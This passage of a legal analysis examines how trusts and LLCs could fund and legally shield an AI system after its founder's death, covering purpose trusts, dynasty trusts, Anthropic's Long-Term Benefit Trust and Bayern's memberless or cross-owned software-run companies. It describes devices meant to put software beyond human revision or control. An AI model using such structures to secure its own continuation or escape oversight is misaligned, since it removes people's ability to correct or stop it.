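David Hayton, an English trusts scholar, made much the same argument about enforcement in 2001. He read *Morice* as requiring somebody who can enforce the trust, but not necessarily somebody who benefits from it. Older practice gives him some support, since Brown and Iwobi cite a count of 65 English cases in which courts upheld purpose trusts. Paul Matthews replies that *Morice* was mainly about vagueness, so it cannot settle the question either way. Lionel Smith, another critic, holds that a trust must by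 its nature benefit beneficiaries, which a pure purpose trust does not do. If Smith is right, adding an enforcer does not solve the problem, and only a legislature can. Crawford's claim would still largely hold in America, where the legislatures have acted, but English judges would be less likely to reach the same result without legislation.

The more serious threat to an American companion trust is probably that a court will find its purpose capricious. Courts have refused to let trustees destroy a house, publish worthless writings or exhibit worthless art. The Restatement's test is whether the purpose satisfies a desire that many people have, even if most do not, and whether the sum is reasonable. Few people today want to fund a chatbot after their own deaths, but grief over withdrawn models suggests that the wish is not merely one person's eccentricity. A judge might be more sympathetic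 if a surviving spouse still talked to the companion every evening than if it ran with nobody to talk to.

A companion's owner may also want to forbid changes, since a retrained model might no longer be the companion she knew. The law disfavors such conditions on outright gifts. Simmons (2018), in *A Will for Willa Cather*, gives the example of a restored 1963 Ford Thunderbird whose owner wants to stop every later owner from fitting chrome wheels. The ban would probably be unenforceable, because it would destroy part of what it means to own the car and make the car harder to sell. Simmons proposes a purpose trust for a similar problem, keeping an author's letters private after her death. The trustee holds the letters subject to the restriction, and a private enforcer can go to court if the trustee publishes them. A trust for an AI companion could likewise hold the model's weights as property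 that the trustee must preserve unaltered.

Crawford criticises these developments, arguing that trust law has moved from protecting beneficiaries towards carrying out settlors' wishes, and that this shift displaces people who hold rights and gives trustees more discretion. She would keep purpose trusts, but with stricter duties and with caps on their duration and resources. Oversight has also declined in some trusts that have beneficiaries. *Fiduciary Governance Without Beneficiaries* (Crawford, 2026) points to "silent" trusts, which limit what beneficiaries know. A beneficiary who does not know about a trust is no more able to monitor the trustee than an AI system that cannot sue.

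### Trusts that own businesses

The most developed modern purpose trusts own companies. The founders of Organically Grown Company, an Oregon distributor of organic food with about 200 employees, wanted to retire without selling to a buyer who might drop the company's environmental mission. Oregon's version of section 409 limits a purpose trust to 90 years and lets a judge decide that the trust holds more of the business than its purpose requires. The founders hoped the company would last longer than that and did not want a judge to have this power, so in 2018 they set up a perpetual purpose trust in Delaware, with a Delaware trustee.

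Gary then drafted an Oregon statute, passed in 2019, for what she named the stewardship trust, a purpose trust designed to hold a business. She thought a single enforcer was a poor choice for a company meant to last indefinitely, since one person will eventually be unable to serve and may not reflect everyone's wishes. A stewardship trust has a committee through which employees and others with a stake in the business can help oversee it. The founder could use such a committee for her AI system, though she would have to find people who care whether the system survives. A stewardship trust could in principle also own a company that software runs.

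Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a purpose trust for a different task, which is to influence who sits on the company's board. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who worked on the design as the company's outside lawyers, explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust relies on Delaware's section 3556 and shares the company's purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

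Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one Class T share, which elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* cites the company's registration statement in reporting that the share carries no economic rights. The trust therefore has no claim on the profits of a business worth more than $1 trillion, and no returns to reinvest. A court with the power to remove property beyond what the trust's purpose requires would have little to remove, since the share's value lies in its votes.

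The trustees are human. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five members with no financial interest in the company, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. They include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, according to DT Next's *Corporate experiment*. Another trustee joined in October 2026, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The trust's purpose is not to keep any Claude model running, and no AI system has a right to its property.

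It has better enforcement than most purpose trusts because the company can enforce it, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned enough shares for long enough. They have money at stake and good lawyers. But their interests differ from the trust's purpose, since a stockholder may sue to protect a profit that the trustees would have given up for safety. The founder's AI system has no obvious equivalent enforcer. A hosting company with a long contract would want the trustee to stay solvent, but mainly so that it gets paid.

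Morley and colleagues also describe a failsafe that lets a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Outsiders can't easily check how large that majority must be, because the trust agreement was not public when loops (2026) described the company in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that October. Before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it gave its seven founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor quoted by DT Next, says that a founder-controlled committee can help overrule one of the trust's four appointments. He thinks the changes "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally altering how the company is governed. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, goes further, reading the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Under either reading, living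 people can revise the arrangement if it works badly. A founder who wanted to protect her AI system from interference would probably leave out any power to revise its trust.

### Where the $10 million would survive

If the founder dies in England in 2026 and English law governs her trust, the trust almost certainly fails. The money goes to whoever takes the rest of her estate, and the system runs until somebody stops paying for it. Her best alternative there is to pay an annuity to a human caretaker, on Rounds's model, but Gray's rule would then apply again. England's Law Commission planned to look at purpose trusts as part of a wider review, but that work stalled in 2023, according to Brown and Iwobi.

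In an American state that adopted section 409 with its 21-year period, the trust is valid and ends in 2047. The time limit also lets her leave what remains to whichever of her descendants are alive in 2047, because that date falls within 21 years of her death and the gift satisfies Gray's rule. The same gift was void when it depended on the system shutting down at an unknown date.

Scotland would let the trust continue without a fixed end, but the Scottish Law Commission, whose report led to the 2024 Act, took the view that a trust must confer an identifiable benefit. The companion would provide one to the people who talk to it. If they died and the system kept running with no users, a court might decide that the purpose had become inappropriate and redirect the money.

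Delaware offers the founder the most, because a purpose trust there can last indefinitely, the statute has no excess clause, and she does not have to live in the state. Organically Grown Company used a Delaware trust although it was based in Oregon. Anthropic, whose address is in San Francisco, secured Delaware law for its trust partly by giving a Delaware trust institution a few administrative powers. If her home state has a 21-year limit, the founder can therefore avoid it by setting up the trust under Delaware law.

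Her trustee must still apply the property "only to its intended use", so the wording of the purpose would have to cover the $150,000 a year that the fund earns beyond the server bill. If the deed requires the trustee only to keep the system running, an enforcer could object to the trustee accumulating money that the system does not need. If it also requires the trustee to build up the fund against future costs, saving the surplus is part of the purpose, and the enforcer's job is to make sure the trustee keeps saving it.

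## Dynasty trusts and the repeal of perpetuity limits in American states

Delaware repealed its rule against perpetuities for most trust property in 1995. Its legislators wanted to attract business from rich families, who were looking for trusts that could support their descendants forever and avoid a federal tax at each death. More than half the states now allow such trusts to last for centuries or indefinitely. An AI system cannot be the beneficiary of one, but a company that it runs might be, and two lawyers have proposed letting a program direct such a trust.

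### How a dynasty trust works

In *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust*, Dukeminier and Krier adopt an older definition of a dynasty trust as one set up "primarily to perpetuate the trust estate" for as long as possible. It usually does this through a chain of life interests. Its opposite, a caretaker trust, provides for particular people and ends within a lifetime or so.

In their typical example, a mother puts $1.1 million into a trust that pays its income to her daughter for life. When the daughter dies, the trustee divides the fund into a share for each of her children, and each share is divided again when that child dies. If one branch of the family dies out, its share goes to the others. The trust also gives each descendant in turn a special power of appointment, a right to redirect a share of the capital to other family members but not to themselves. A generation that dislikes the arrangement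 can use this power to change or end it.

Gray's rule would invalidate the interests of distant descendants, because those interests might vest too late. But if the settlor already has a living grandchild, the first generation to gain from repeal is the settlor's great-great-grandchildren, who share about 6 per cent of the settlor's genes. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005) make this calculation in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds* to show how little the ordinary settlor has to gain personally from a perpetual trust.

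### The tax of 1986

Taxes gave families a reason to create long-lasting trusts. Since 1916 the federal estate tax has applied to property that people pass on when they die. A life interest ends when its holder dies, so the holder has no interest to pass on and no estate tax is due on it. Lawyers therefore created trusts that gave life interests to a child, then to grandchildren, then to great-grandchildren. The family paid estate tax on the property when the settlor died and might not pay it again for a hundred years.

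Congress closed the gap in 1986 with the generation-skipping transfer tax, or GST tax. It taxes property that passes to someone two or more generations below the settlor, at the top estate tax rate, which was 40 per cent in 2014. In the example, the family would owe it when the daughter died and again when her children died.

But Congress also gave each settlor an exemption, originally $1 million. By 2014 it had risen to $5.34 million, or twice that for a married couple (Waggoner 2014, *Congress Promotes Perpetual Trusts*). Any growth in the exempt money is also exempt. Congress set no time limit on the exemption because it expected state perpetuity law to supply one. If a state abolished its rule against perpetuities, an exempt trust there could avoid the tax for ever.

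Sitkoff and Schanzenbach repeat an estate planner's illustration of how much avoiding GST tax could be worth, though they doubt his assumptions. A $1 million fund that grows at 5 per cent a year after income tax becomes $131.5 million in a century without GST tax, or $10.4 million if the family pays the tax every 25 years. Neither figure allows for inflation. The first is nearly thirteen times the second, and this ratio would be the same at any growth rate because it depends only on the tax rate and the number of times the family pays.

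Idaho, South Dakota and Wisconsin had abolished the rule against perpetuities before 1986, for reasons unrelated to the generation-skipping transfer (GST) tax, and few people seem to have made perpetual trusts there. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2006), in *Perpetuities or Taxes?*, found that repeal brought a state no extra trust business until the GST tax existed, and concluded that the tax prompted the rise of the perpetual trust. Mary Louise Fellows, whom Waggoner cites, thinks the exemption from the tax triggered a dynastic impulse that people already had.

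### Delaware, South Dakota and the states that followed

Delaware had long been a centre of the trust business. In 1986 its institutions held 2 per cent of the trust money that American trustees reported to federal authorities, although the state had only a quarter of 1 per cent of the population. A 1933 statute had loosened the state's perpetuity law by starting a new perpetuity period whenever someone exercised a power of appointment. This made endless trusts possible until Congress taxed the manoeuvre. In 1986 Delaware loosened the law again by replacing the rule for trusts with a flat limit of 110 years.

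The 1995 law removed that limit for personal property, such as shares, bonds and cash, but kept it for land. The official summary of the bill said that Idaho, Wisconsin and South Dakota had a "competitive advantage" in attracting trusts. It also predicted that compound growth over decades would give such states a substantial base of capital.

South Dakota replaced the rule against perpetuities with a rule against suspending the power to sell property. A trust complies if the trustee can sell its assets and reinvest the proceeds, so the fund can last forever even though no particular asset has to stay in it. South Dakota also has no state income tax. Dukeminier and Krier give this as the reason it gained much more trust business after 1986 than Idaho and Wisconsin, which do have one. Most of the customers lived elsewhere, and banks from New York and California opened South Dakota branches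 to serve them.

Eight states authorised perpetual trusts between 1997 and 2000. New Jersey's legislature stated that it was acting so that local banks could offer dynasty trusts, as banks in other states did. Florida's banks wanted full repeal, but legislators settled on a 360-year limit. A Florida law professor told Dukeminier and Krier of a rumour that legislators had multiplied the uniform rule's 90 years by four. He could not vouch for the rumour but was certain that the number was arbitrary.

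Waggoner's list for 2014 has nineteen states, plus the District of Columbia, where a trust could last forever, and eight more states that allowed between 360 and 1,000 years. Minnesota raised its limit from 90 years to 500 in May 2025, according to Mercer Advisors' *What changed with Minnesota's dynasty trust law in 2025?* That makes 28 states, assuming none of the others has since restored a shorter limit. *500 Year Trusts in Minnesota*, a page by the law firm Gislason & Hunter, gives a higher figure of more than 30 other states, but it counts every state that allows trusts to last longer than 90 years. Texas kept its rule for years before relaxing it too, according to Estateably's *Texas Dynasty Trusts*.

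### Moving a trust, and the $100 billion

To bring a trust under another state's law, lawyers usually advise the settlor to name that law in the trust deed, appoint a trustee in the state and give the trustee custody of the fund. One South Dakota company keeps the records, carries out the trades and administers the trust in the state, while letting customers use their own lawyers and investment managers elsewhere. These connections make it more likely that courts in other states will respect the choice of law, although as of 2005 Sitkoff and Schanzenbach knew of no definitive appellate decision on the question.

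Dukeminier and Krier suggest that someone with the power to replace the trustee, or to put the property into a new trust, could also move an existing trust to a state that allows perpetual ones. In a family trust, a descendant would normally hold this power. The founder of a trust for an AI system would have to give it to an enforcer or an adviser if she wanted the trust to be able to leave a state that brought back a time limit.

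To measure how much money had followed the change in the law, Sitkoff and Schanzenbach used the total trust holdings that banks and other institutional trustees report to federal banking authorities each year. Many scholars had assumed that private trusts could not be counted because they are not in any public register. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach compared how trust assets changed in states that repealed the rule with how they changed over the same years in states that did not. The comparison separates the effect of repeal from nationwide causes such as a rising stock market. They counted a state as having repealed the rule if its law allowed trusts that were perpetual in practice, including those limited to several centuries. They also controlled for other changes in state trust law that might attract money.

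On average, repeal increased a state's reported trust assets by about $6 billion, or 20 per cent, and the average account by about $200,000. Seventeen states repealed the rule during the period, so an estimated $100 billion had moved to them by 2003, about a tenth of all the trust assets reported that year.

The gains went only to states that did not tax the income of out-of-state trusts. Repeal therefore brought in no direct tax revenue, which is usually thought to be why states compete for business. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach think local interest groups better explain repeal, since banks and lawyers earn fees from the trusts whether or not the state collects any tax. Banks would have the same reason to welcome a fund for an AI system, which could pay fees indefinitely and would have no heirs to object to them.

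The $100 billion does not measure how much property families have tied up for ever. Waggoner notes that clients tend to put the exempt amount into a perpetual trust and then move much more of their wealth to the same trustee, and that the reports omit family trust companies, which administer the trusts of a single very rich family and do not report to federal agencies. The study found mainly money leaving one state for another, though Estateably's marketing presents the figure as an increase in trust assets that Texas was missing.

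### Constitutions that forbid perpetuities

Nine state constitutions ban "perpetuities", and an ordinary statute cannot override them. North Carolina adopted the first ban in 1776, in a declaration of rights that called perpetuities and monopolies "contrary to the genius of a free State" (Legal History Blog 2014, quoting an article by Joshua Tate). Five of the nine nevertheless have statutes that allow perpetual trusts.

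Horowitz and Sitkoff argue in *Unconstitutional Perpetual Trusts* that those statutes are invalid. They read the bans as aimed at entails, such as the old fee tail, and at any other device that worked the same way, which they think includes a perpetual family trust. Cronan likewise treats such a trust as a revival of the problem the fee tail once posed.

The North Carolina Court of Appeals took the other side in *Brown Brothers Harriman Trust Co. v. Benson* (2010). It read the state's ban on perpetuities as directed at unreasonable restraints on selling property, not at interests that vest late, so a statute that lets a trust continue for ever is valid as long as someone can sell the assets. The Arizona Attorney General, however, has advised that the state's 500-year perpetuity period and its exception for perpetual trusts are both likely unconstitutional. That opinion does not bind a court,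 but a lawyer choosing a state for a trust would be unlikely to ignore it. Nevada voters refused in 2002 to remove the ban from their constitution, but within three years the legislature had adopted a 365-year period.

Horowitz and Sitkoff conclude that states with a ban cannot recognise perpetual trusts, so the bans could affect a founder who sets up her trust elsewhere. It is harder to predict how the bans would apply to a trust for an AI system. An AI system has no family line, so a ban on entails might not cover its trust. If a ban concerns restraints on sale, the investments and chips would cause no difficulty, since the trustee can sell and replace them, but an instruction never to part with the model's weights might breach the ban.

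### The argument over perpetual trusts

Waggoner's first objections concern the settlor's family. By the fourteenth generation, about 300 years after the settlor's death, her descendants are no more closely related to her than strangers are. Assuming two children per couple and 25 years between generations, he also projects that a trust would have about 450 living beneficiaries after 150 years, 7,000 after 250 and 114,500 after 350, any of whom could sue the trustee.

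The projection applies to a trust that keeps a single fund for all the descendants. In the trust Dukeminier and Krier describe, the fund divides at each death, so remote cousins would not have to share a trustee's attention. But dividing the fund adds the expense of administering thousands of shrinking shares. Waggoner also expects management costs to rise, trust deeds to become obsolete and trustees to keep changing.

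Crawford answered an earlier version of these objections in *Who Is Afraid of Perpetual Trusts?* (2012). In the abstract on TaxProf Blog, she calls them misplaced and exaggerated, and says that the legal system has too little experience of perpetual trusts to judge them, so she would wait and see. But the crowding Waggoner predicts would take more than a century to appear, and by then these trusts would hold a very large amount of property. In more recent work, Crawford favours caps on the duration of purpose trusts. The two positions are compatible, because a dynasty trust, unlike a purpose trust, has descendants who can take the trustee to court.

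Waggoner's first two objections do not apply to a trust that supports only an AI system, because the system has no descendants to become strangers or to multiply. His points about costs, obsolete deeds and changing trustees still apply. Obsolete deeds would be a worse problem than in a family trust, because computing changes faster than families do.

Ray Madoff, a law professor at Boston College, objects to the effect of perpetual trusts on the rest of society. ABA Journal's *States' Repeal of Rule Against Perpetuities Creates US Aristocracy, Law Prof Says* reports her argument that a dynasty trust can avoid the payouts that shrink an ordinary trust. The trustee buys houses, artwork, aircraft or whole businesses and lets the family use them. Because the trust still owns these assets, they pass to the next generation free of tax and out of reach of creditors.

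Although they worry about perpetual trusts, Dukeminier and Krier reject much of this criticism. They cite *Forbes*'s estimate that two-thirds of the 400 richest Americans were self-made, and they find no evidence that private trusts harm the economy or give trustees undue power. They also discuss Thomas Gallanis's reply to the claim that each generation wants to own its property outright. He argues that many beneficiaries are better off with a trust, including children, people with creditors and people who manage money badly. But Dukeminier and Krier were writing in 2003, when the oldest of the tax-exempt trusts were only seventeen years old.

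They are most concerned about duration itself, because circumstances change and the number of beneficiaries grows over time. They are also troubled that legislatures gave up the rule with little thought about its merits. But they acknowledge that the rule may already have been outmoded, and that the tax may only have given a powerful group a reason to remove it.

Waggoner wants Congress to limit how long the exemption lasts, and he suspects that it has not acted because the revenue loss is so far in the future. In *Anti Trusts*, Kades proposes changing trust law itself by replacing the private trust with a narrower form that keeps useful family trusts and blocks dynasties. He observes that other legal entities have clear owners, a clear purpose, or both, while a private trust can divide ownership in any way and serve almost any purpose.

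Fein (2022), in *A Defense of Perpetual Trusts* (*ACTEC Law Journal*), gives the broadest defence of repeal, though Fein concedes that dynasty trusts are unsavoury. Fein argues that critics have looked only at dynasty trusts and missed perpetual trusts that do some good, such as private foundations and the stewardship trusts that own businesses. These once needed a special exemption from the legislature. Now that anyone can create a perpetual trust, Fein expects new and beneficial kinds to appear. This argument helps the founder more than any defence of dynasties does, but she would have to show that keeping her AI system running benefits society. Repeal also lets people create perpetual trusts for purposes that benefit nobody.

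### A program that decides as the settlor would

Software could make the decisions in a dynasty trust. In *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?*, Murphy (2025) proposes a program that would be trained on the settlor's wishes, as recorded in emails, texts, journals and answers to hypothetical questions. He developed the idea with David Hirsch, his law partner at McGuireWoods, and they call the program a settlor-trained AI trustee.

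Murphy's examples are real disputes over what a dead person wanted, which the trustees could have asked a settlor-trained program if they had had one. Beryl Buck left a fortune for needy people in one California county. Its value rose so much after her death that the trustees considered also helping people in other counties, and a court had to work out whether she would have agreed. Joseph Pulitzer wanted his family to keep his newspaper, *The World*, for reasons beyond profit, but it later began losing money.

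A program cannot legally be a trustee, so Murphy suggests making an LLC the trustee. A human manager would run the LLC under an operating agreement that requires the manager to follow the program's directions. The manager could also catch the program's errors. In more cautious versions, the program only advises a human trustee or shares decisions with one. Murphy warns that giving the program too much control could defeat the purpose of the trust, because tax authorities might treat the settlor as never having given up the property and tax it as part of her estate.

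The proposal would partly answer Waggoner's point about obsolete deeds, but it would make the dead hand much stronger. Dukeminier and Krier explain that English judges let a father control his land for roughly the lifetimes of people he knew, since he could judge their abilities. A program trained on a settlor's papers could receive information about descendants born 200 years after her death, but it could only estimate what she would have thought of them, and nobody could check the estimate with her. If trustees had to follow these estimates, her descendants might lose the special powers that let each generation change the plan.

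None of this gives the program a claim on the money. Buck's trust would still have existed to benefit needy people, and Pulitzer's to benefit his family. The trust would pay to run the program, just as it pays an accountant, but a trustee who spent more on it than the work required would be taking money from the beneficiaries. If the program recommended the extra spending, the trustee would have good reason to doubt the advice.

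### Putting an AI system, or its company, in the family's place

The founder might instead want her AI system to be the beneficiary, as descendants are in a dynasty trust. It cannot be a beneficiary while it is not a legal person.

A settlor could try naming an AI system as a beneficiary from whatever date the law recognizes it as one. In *Fiduciary Governance Without Beneficiaries*, whose abstract appears on LexBlog, Crawford argues that trust law's existing tools for uncertain future interests can already accommodate embryos as beneficiaries, even though the person may never exist. A court might extend this reasoning to software, though that would be a considerable step. Under Gray's rule, the gift to the system would be void because recognition might come in 300 years or never. That objection doesn't apply in a state that has abolished the rule, but the trust would still need a valid purpose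 or a human beneficiary until the system is recognized.

The founder could more easily use the practice that Madoff criticises. She could create a dynasty trust for her descendants and have the trustee own the AI system for their use, much as other trustees hold a house or an aircraft. The descendants could sue if the trustee neglected the system. But they might lose interest in it, and a descendant with a special power of appointment could direct the money to other family members.

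The founder could also name a company as the beneficiary and have the AI system run it. Unlike the system, the company could receive the trust's income and sue the trustee. If the company exists when the trust begins, its interest can vest at once, which satisfies Gray's rule in states that have kept it. Kades describes the spendthrift clause, which stops a beneficiary from selling its interest and keeps its creditors away from the trust's assets. If such a clause held up for a company, it could protect the trust's capital from mistakes such as a ruinous hosting contract.

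The tax advantage that led people to create dynasty trusts would matter much less to her, because a company does not die and so there are no deaths at which to save tax. If she used a purpose trust with no beneficiary, the GST tax might even apply once at the start. Under Waggoner's definitions, a trust in which nobody holds an interest can count as a recipient two generations below the settlor, provided that it can never distribute money to anyone in a generation closer to her.

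But the company would ordinarily have human owners, who could replace the AI system as manager, take the profits or close the business. The system would therefore control the income only for as long as the owners allowed it to.

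## Companies with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law lets a founder leave a company with no human owners. The founder creates an LLC, has it adopt an operating agreement under which it carries out a program's decisions, transfers her property to it and resigns as its only member. Scholars disagree about whether the company can last more than a few months after she resigns.

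### How the technique works

Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, began with software that could earn its own income. He imagined a network of vending machines that pays people in bitcoin to install and refill it, and that might charge less than its rivals because it has no owner expecting a profit. Cryptocurrency gave such a program money but no legal standing, which he thought an LLC could provide. The legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen had already imagined a company without owners in 1986, in the form of a corporation that bought back all its own shares.

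Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, divides the technique into four steps:

1. The founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She has it adopt an operating agreement under which it takes whatever actions the software determines, on any terms she sets.
3. She transfers the machines that run the software, and any intellectual property in it, to the company.
4. She "dissociates", which is the statutory word for ceasing to be a member.

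The second step gives the software its power. It relies on Bayern's view of an agreement as a kind of algorithm, set out in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017). A contract can make a company's next action depend on a program's output, just as it can make a payment depend on a share price. Bayern's colleague Lauren Scholz has suggested that a contract that defers to an algorithm may be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern answers that courts enforce vaguer agreements, and that the drafter can be as precise as necessary. The founder with $10 million would have to identify her AI system by its weights and conversation record, and specify how anyone could check that an instruction came from it.

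An ordinary corporation would not work because, as Fagan points out, American jurisdictions require its directors to be natural persons. LLC statutes leave far more to the founder. Bayern (2021) describes the modern LLC as an entity "governed only or mainly by an operating agreement" and thinks lawyers have largely failed to notice how much this changes.

### What the company could do, and what would still bind it

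The company could own chips and shares, sign a hosting contract, open a bank account and hire people. It could also sue to recover stolen cryptocurrency, which a program cannot do on its own.

Bayern's claim covers only these everyday legal capacities. It does not settle whether the company could also invoke constitutional rights, for instance if a state seized its property. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, describes three ways a court might answer. The court could protect every legal person alike. It could protect companies only because people act through them, in which case this company would have no such rights. Or it could recognise a right to property while refusing rights with a more "human touch", such as free speech in an election.

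The law would treat the company like any other LLC in its dealings with outsiders. Regulators could forbid it to do something, people it injured could sue it, and the state could seek to dissolve it. Lawsuits would be a particular danger, because a court can rule against a defendant that doesn't reply. Bayern suggests hiring a lawyer at the start with power only to defend the company. In 2014 he also imagined states letting such companies exist if they paid an annual fee, provided an electronic address for court papers and satisfied any judgments against them. States already ask nearly the same of every LLC, except that the address is usually physical.

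Leaving the company would not free the founder from responsibility either. An LLC protects its members from the company's debts but not from the consequences of their own wrongdoing. If she set an unreasonably dangerous system in motion, its victims could sue her for negligence. Fagan adds that when a business spins off a company that has no managers, courts can still make the creator pay under existing doctrines such as veil-piercing, in which a court disregards the legal separation between a company and whoever stands behind it.

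### The departure of the last member

The dispute centres on the fourth step. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after "90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". If the founder resigned on 1 January 2027 and her operating agreement did not cover this situation, the company would dissolve at the end of March.

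The 90 days have an ordinary use. Bayern gives the example of a family company that passes to the surviving parent when one parent dies. When the second parent dies, the children have 30 days to decide whether to become members. The company may have no members during that time, and nobody would want it to dissolve.

Bayern's argument depends on whether a founder can change the 90-day period. The uniform act lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot override. The list includes a court's power to dissolve a company for fraud, oppression or illegality, but not the 90-day rule. Bayern concludes that the rule is only a default, so an agreement can set a much longer period or none. In 2014 he acknowledged that the omission might be an oversight. By 2019 he had better evidence. According to an official comment on the act's 2013 revision, every ground for dissolution in the section is a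 default rule except dissolution by a court or by the state's administrators. This makes an oversight unlikely, although the drafters may never have imagined that anyone would use this freedom to keep a company permanently without members.

Fagan reads the uniform act the same way. He applies the standard interpretive principle that when a legislature lists some mandatory grounds for dissolution, it implies that other grounds are not mandatory. He also cites New York's statute, which gives a company with no members 180 days "or such other period as is provided in the operating agreement".

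The New York wording helps Bayern less than it seems to when read alone, because it belongs to a provision for replacing the last member. Within the period, that member's legal representative can agree to continue the company and either join it or name someone who will. An agreement can therefore lengthen the wait for a new member, perhaps to a thousand years, but this does not establish that no new member need ever join. If the founder died while still a member, her executor could also use the provision to become the sole member, and could then normally rewrite the operating agreement. To prevent this, she would have to finish all four steps during her lifetime and make sure that the agreement gave her executor no way to become a member.

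In 2024, Delaware's LLC statute was structured much like New York's, with a default period of 90 days. Delaware therefore doesn't give this founder the clear permission it gives the creator of a purpose trust. But the statute's stated policy, which Bayern quotes, is to give "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract". A Delaware judge faced with a thousand-year waiting period would have to decide whether that policy allows it.

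Virginia may suit her better. Bayern reports that the state's statute allows an LLC to begin with no members and sets no default deadline for finding a new member after the last one leaves.

Even if a court held that the founder's company had dissolved, the company would continue to exist while it was wound up, which involves collecting what others owe it, paying its debts and distributing what is left. This can take years, and the company can still sue and own property in the meantime. Bayern notes that people who are not members may do the winding up, so software could direct that too. Winding up would be a poor basis for holding property for centuries, because its purpose is to bring the company to an end. Bayern, Burri and their co-authors concede that this strategy would indefinitely prolong a state that the law intended to be temporary.

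### Scherer's objection

The lawyer Matthew Scherer argues in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that courts would not tolerate any of this. According to Bayern, who responds to the paper at length, Scherer's main objection is that a company with no members and a program in charge would be absurd and contrary to an LLC statute's intent and structure, even if the statute's literal words allow it. On this view, courts would stop it as they stop other technical abuses.

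Scherer also argues, more narrowly, that a New York company that loses its last member is no longer an LLC, because the state defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons". Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute provides for companies that temporarily have no members. Scherer also points to the statute's use of "him or her" for a manager, which he takes as a sign that legislators expected humans to be in ultimate control. Bayern considers this a drafting habit, since companies have managed other companies in New York for decades.

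Bayern has the better argument about the definitions, because several statutes expressly allow LLCs with no members. The uniform act, for example, provides for "shelf" companies, which lawyers create in advance and keep without members until a customer needs one.

These examples do less to answer the objection about purpose. A shelf company has no members only until the first one joins, and the family company has none only until the children decide. In both cases a person is expected to take over, whereas no one would be expected to take over the founder's company. Bayern accepts that shelf companies differ from self-running ones, but thinks Scherer overlooks this distinction in most of the technical argument.

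Bayern's stronger reply is that judges will face the question only in particular disputes. He imagines a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the company and sue. Bayern asks what the court should do. Returning the house would give the seller a windfall, because the seller has already been paid, and it is hard to see how the neighbours have been wronged. If the company sold cloud storage, it might have completed millions of transactions before anyone objected.

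He also points out that lawyers once regarded the company with a single owner as a loophole. In *Salomon v. Salomon* (1897), as Bayern and his co-authors recount, the House of Lords recognised such a company even though most people had believed Parliament never intended to allow one. The precedent shows that courts can accept a form of company they had not expected. But Salomon's company still had a human owner who profited from it and could control it.

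The founder's heirs would also be more plausible plaintiffs than the neighbours. If a court held that her company had dissolved when she left, they could argue that the money remaining after its debts belonged to her estate. They would have up to $10 million to gain, and no house buyer or storage customer would suffer if they won. A judge might find that case easier than Bayern's examples.

Neither Bayern's 2019 essay nor Fagan's 2026 discussion cites a court ruling on a zero-member company run by software, and Bayern's essay gives no real example of one. Fagan agrees with Bayern about the text of the uniform act, but he thinks companies without human managers are "likely prohibited" and calls their lawfulness beyond 90 days uncertain. Such a company could exist without outsiders knowing, because founders do not generally have to file their operating agreements with the state.

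Bayern treats whether such companies are desirable as a separate question. He defers discussion of Lynn LoPucki's warning that human survival may depend on rejecting Bayern's premises.

### Companies that own each other

If a court insisted that an LLC must have a member, the founder could give it a non-human one. In Bayern's first alternative, the founder creates two LLCs, each with an operating agreement that defers to the software. The founder then makes each LLC a member of the other and resigns from both. Neither company has a human member, but the 90-day period never starts because each still has the other as a member.

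Corporate law bars shares held in a similar circular way from voting, because directors could otherwise use them to entrench themselves. Bayern observes that LLC statutes generally have no such prohibition. A and B would not need to vote anyway, because their operating agreements already determine what they do.

This may be the most promising version for the founder, since it doesn't require a judge to accept a company without members. But A and B both have to stay in existence. If A held the $10 million and the state dissolved B over an unpaid fee, A would have no member once B's winding up was complete, and the original dispute would return. She could reduce this risk by creating several companies with overlapping memberships, but she would have more fees to pay and more filings to make.

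### Members who cannot act

Bayern's second alternative keeps human members but makes them powerless in practice. He calls the obstacles to their acting "vetogates", political scientists' term for the points at which opponents can block a bill. In his extreme example, a company has 1,000 widely scattered members, chosen largely at random and each paid a small amount to join. Any new decision requires 990 of them to meet and agree, but 20 have already accepted a further payment to vote no on everything.

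A less dramatic version needs only four supporters of the project, who remain members of the company. They agree that no one may interfere with the software unless all four consent, and they promise one another not to interfere or ask a court to dissolve the company. If one of them is tempted by the money, the other three can block her.

A single friendly member would be much less secure. Unless the operating agreement prevented it, that member could rewrite the agreement at any time and take the company's gains. The uniform act allows an agreement to require an outsider's approval for amendments, even if the company has only one member.

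Under these arrangements, a member can still ask a court to dissolve a company whose members are deadlocked, but judges rarely agree. A New York appeals court held that deadlock justifies dissolution only if the company "cannot effectively operate under the operating agreement". A company whose software was still paying the server bill would have a good argument against dissolution, because it would be operating as the agreement provides.

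Members also die, so the founder's four supporters would need to be replaced many times over three centuries, and any new member might not care about the AI system. Cross-ownership avoids this problem because both companies can exist indefinitely.

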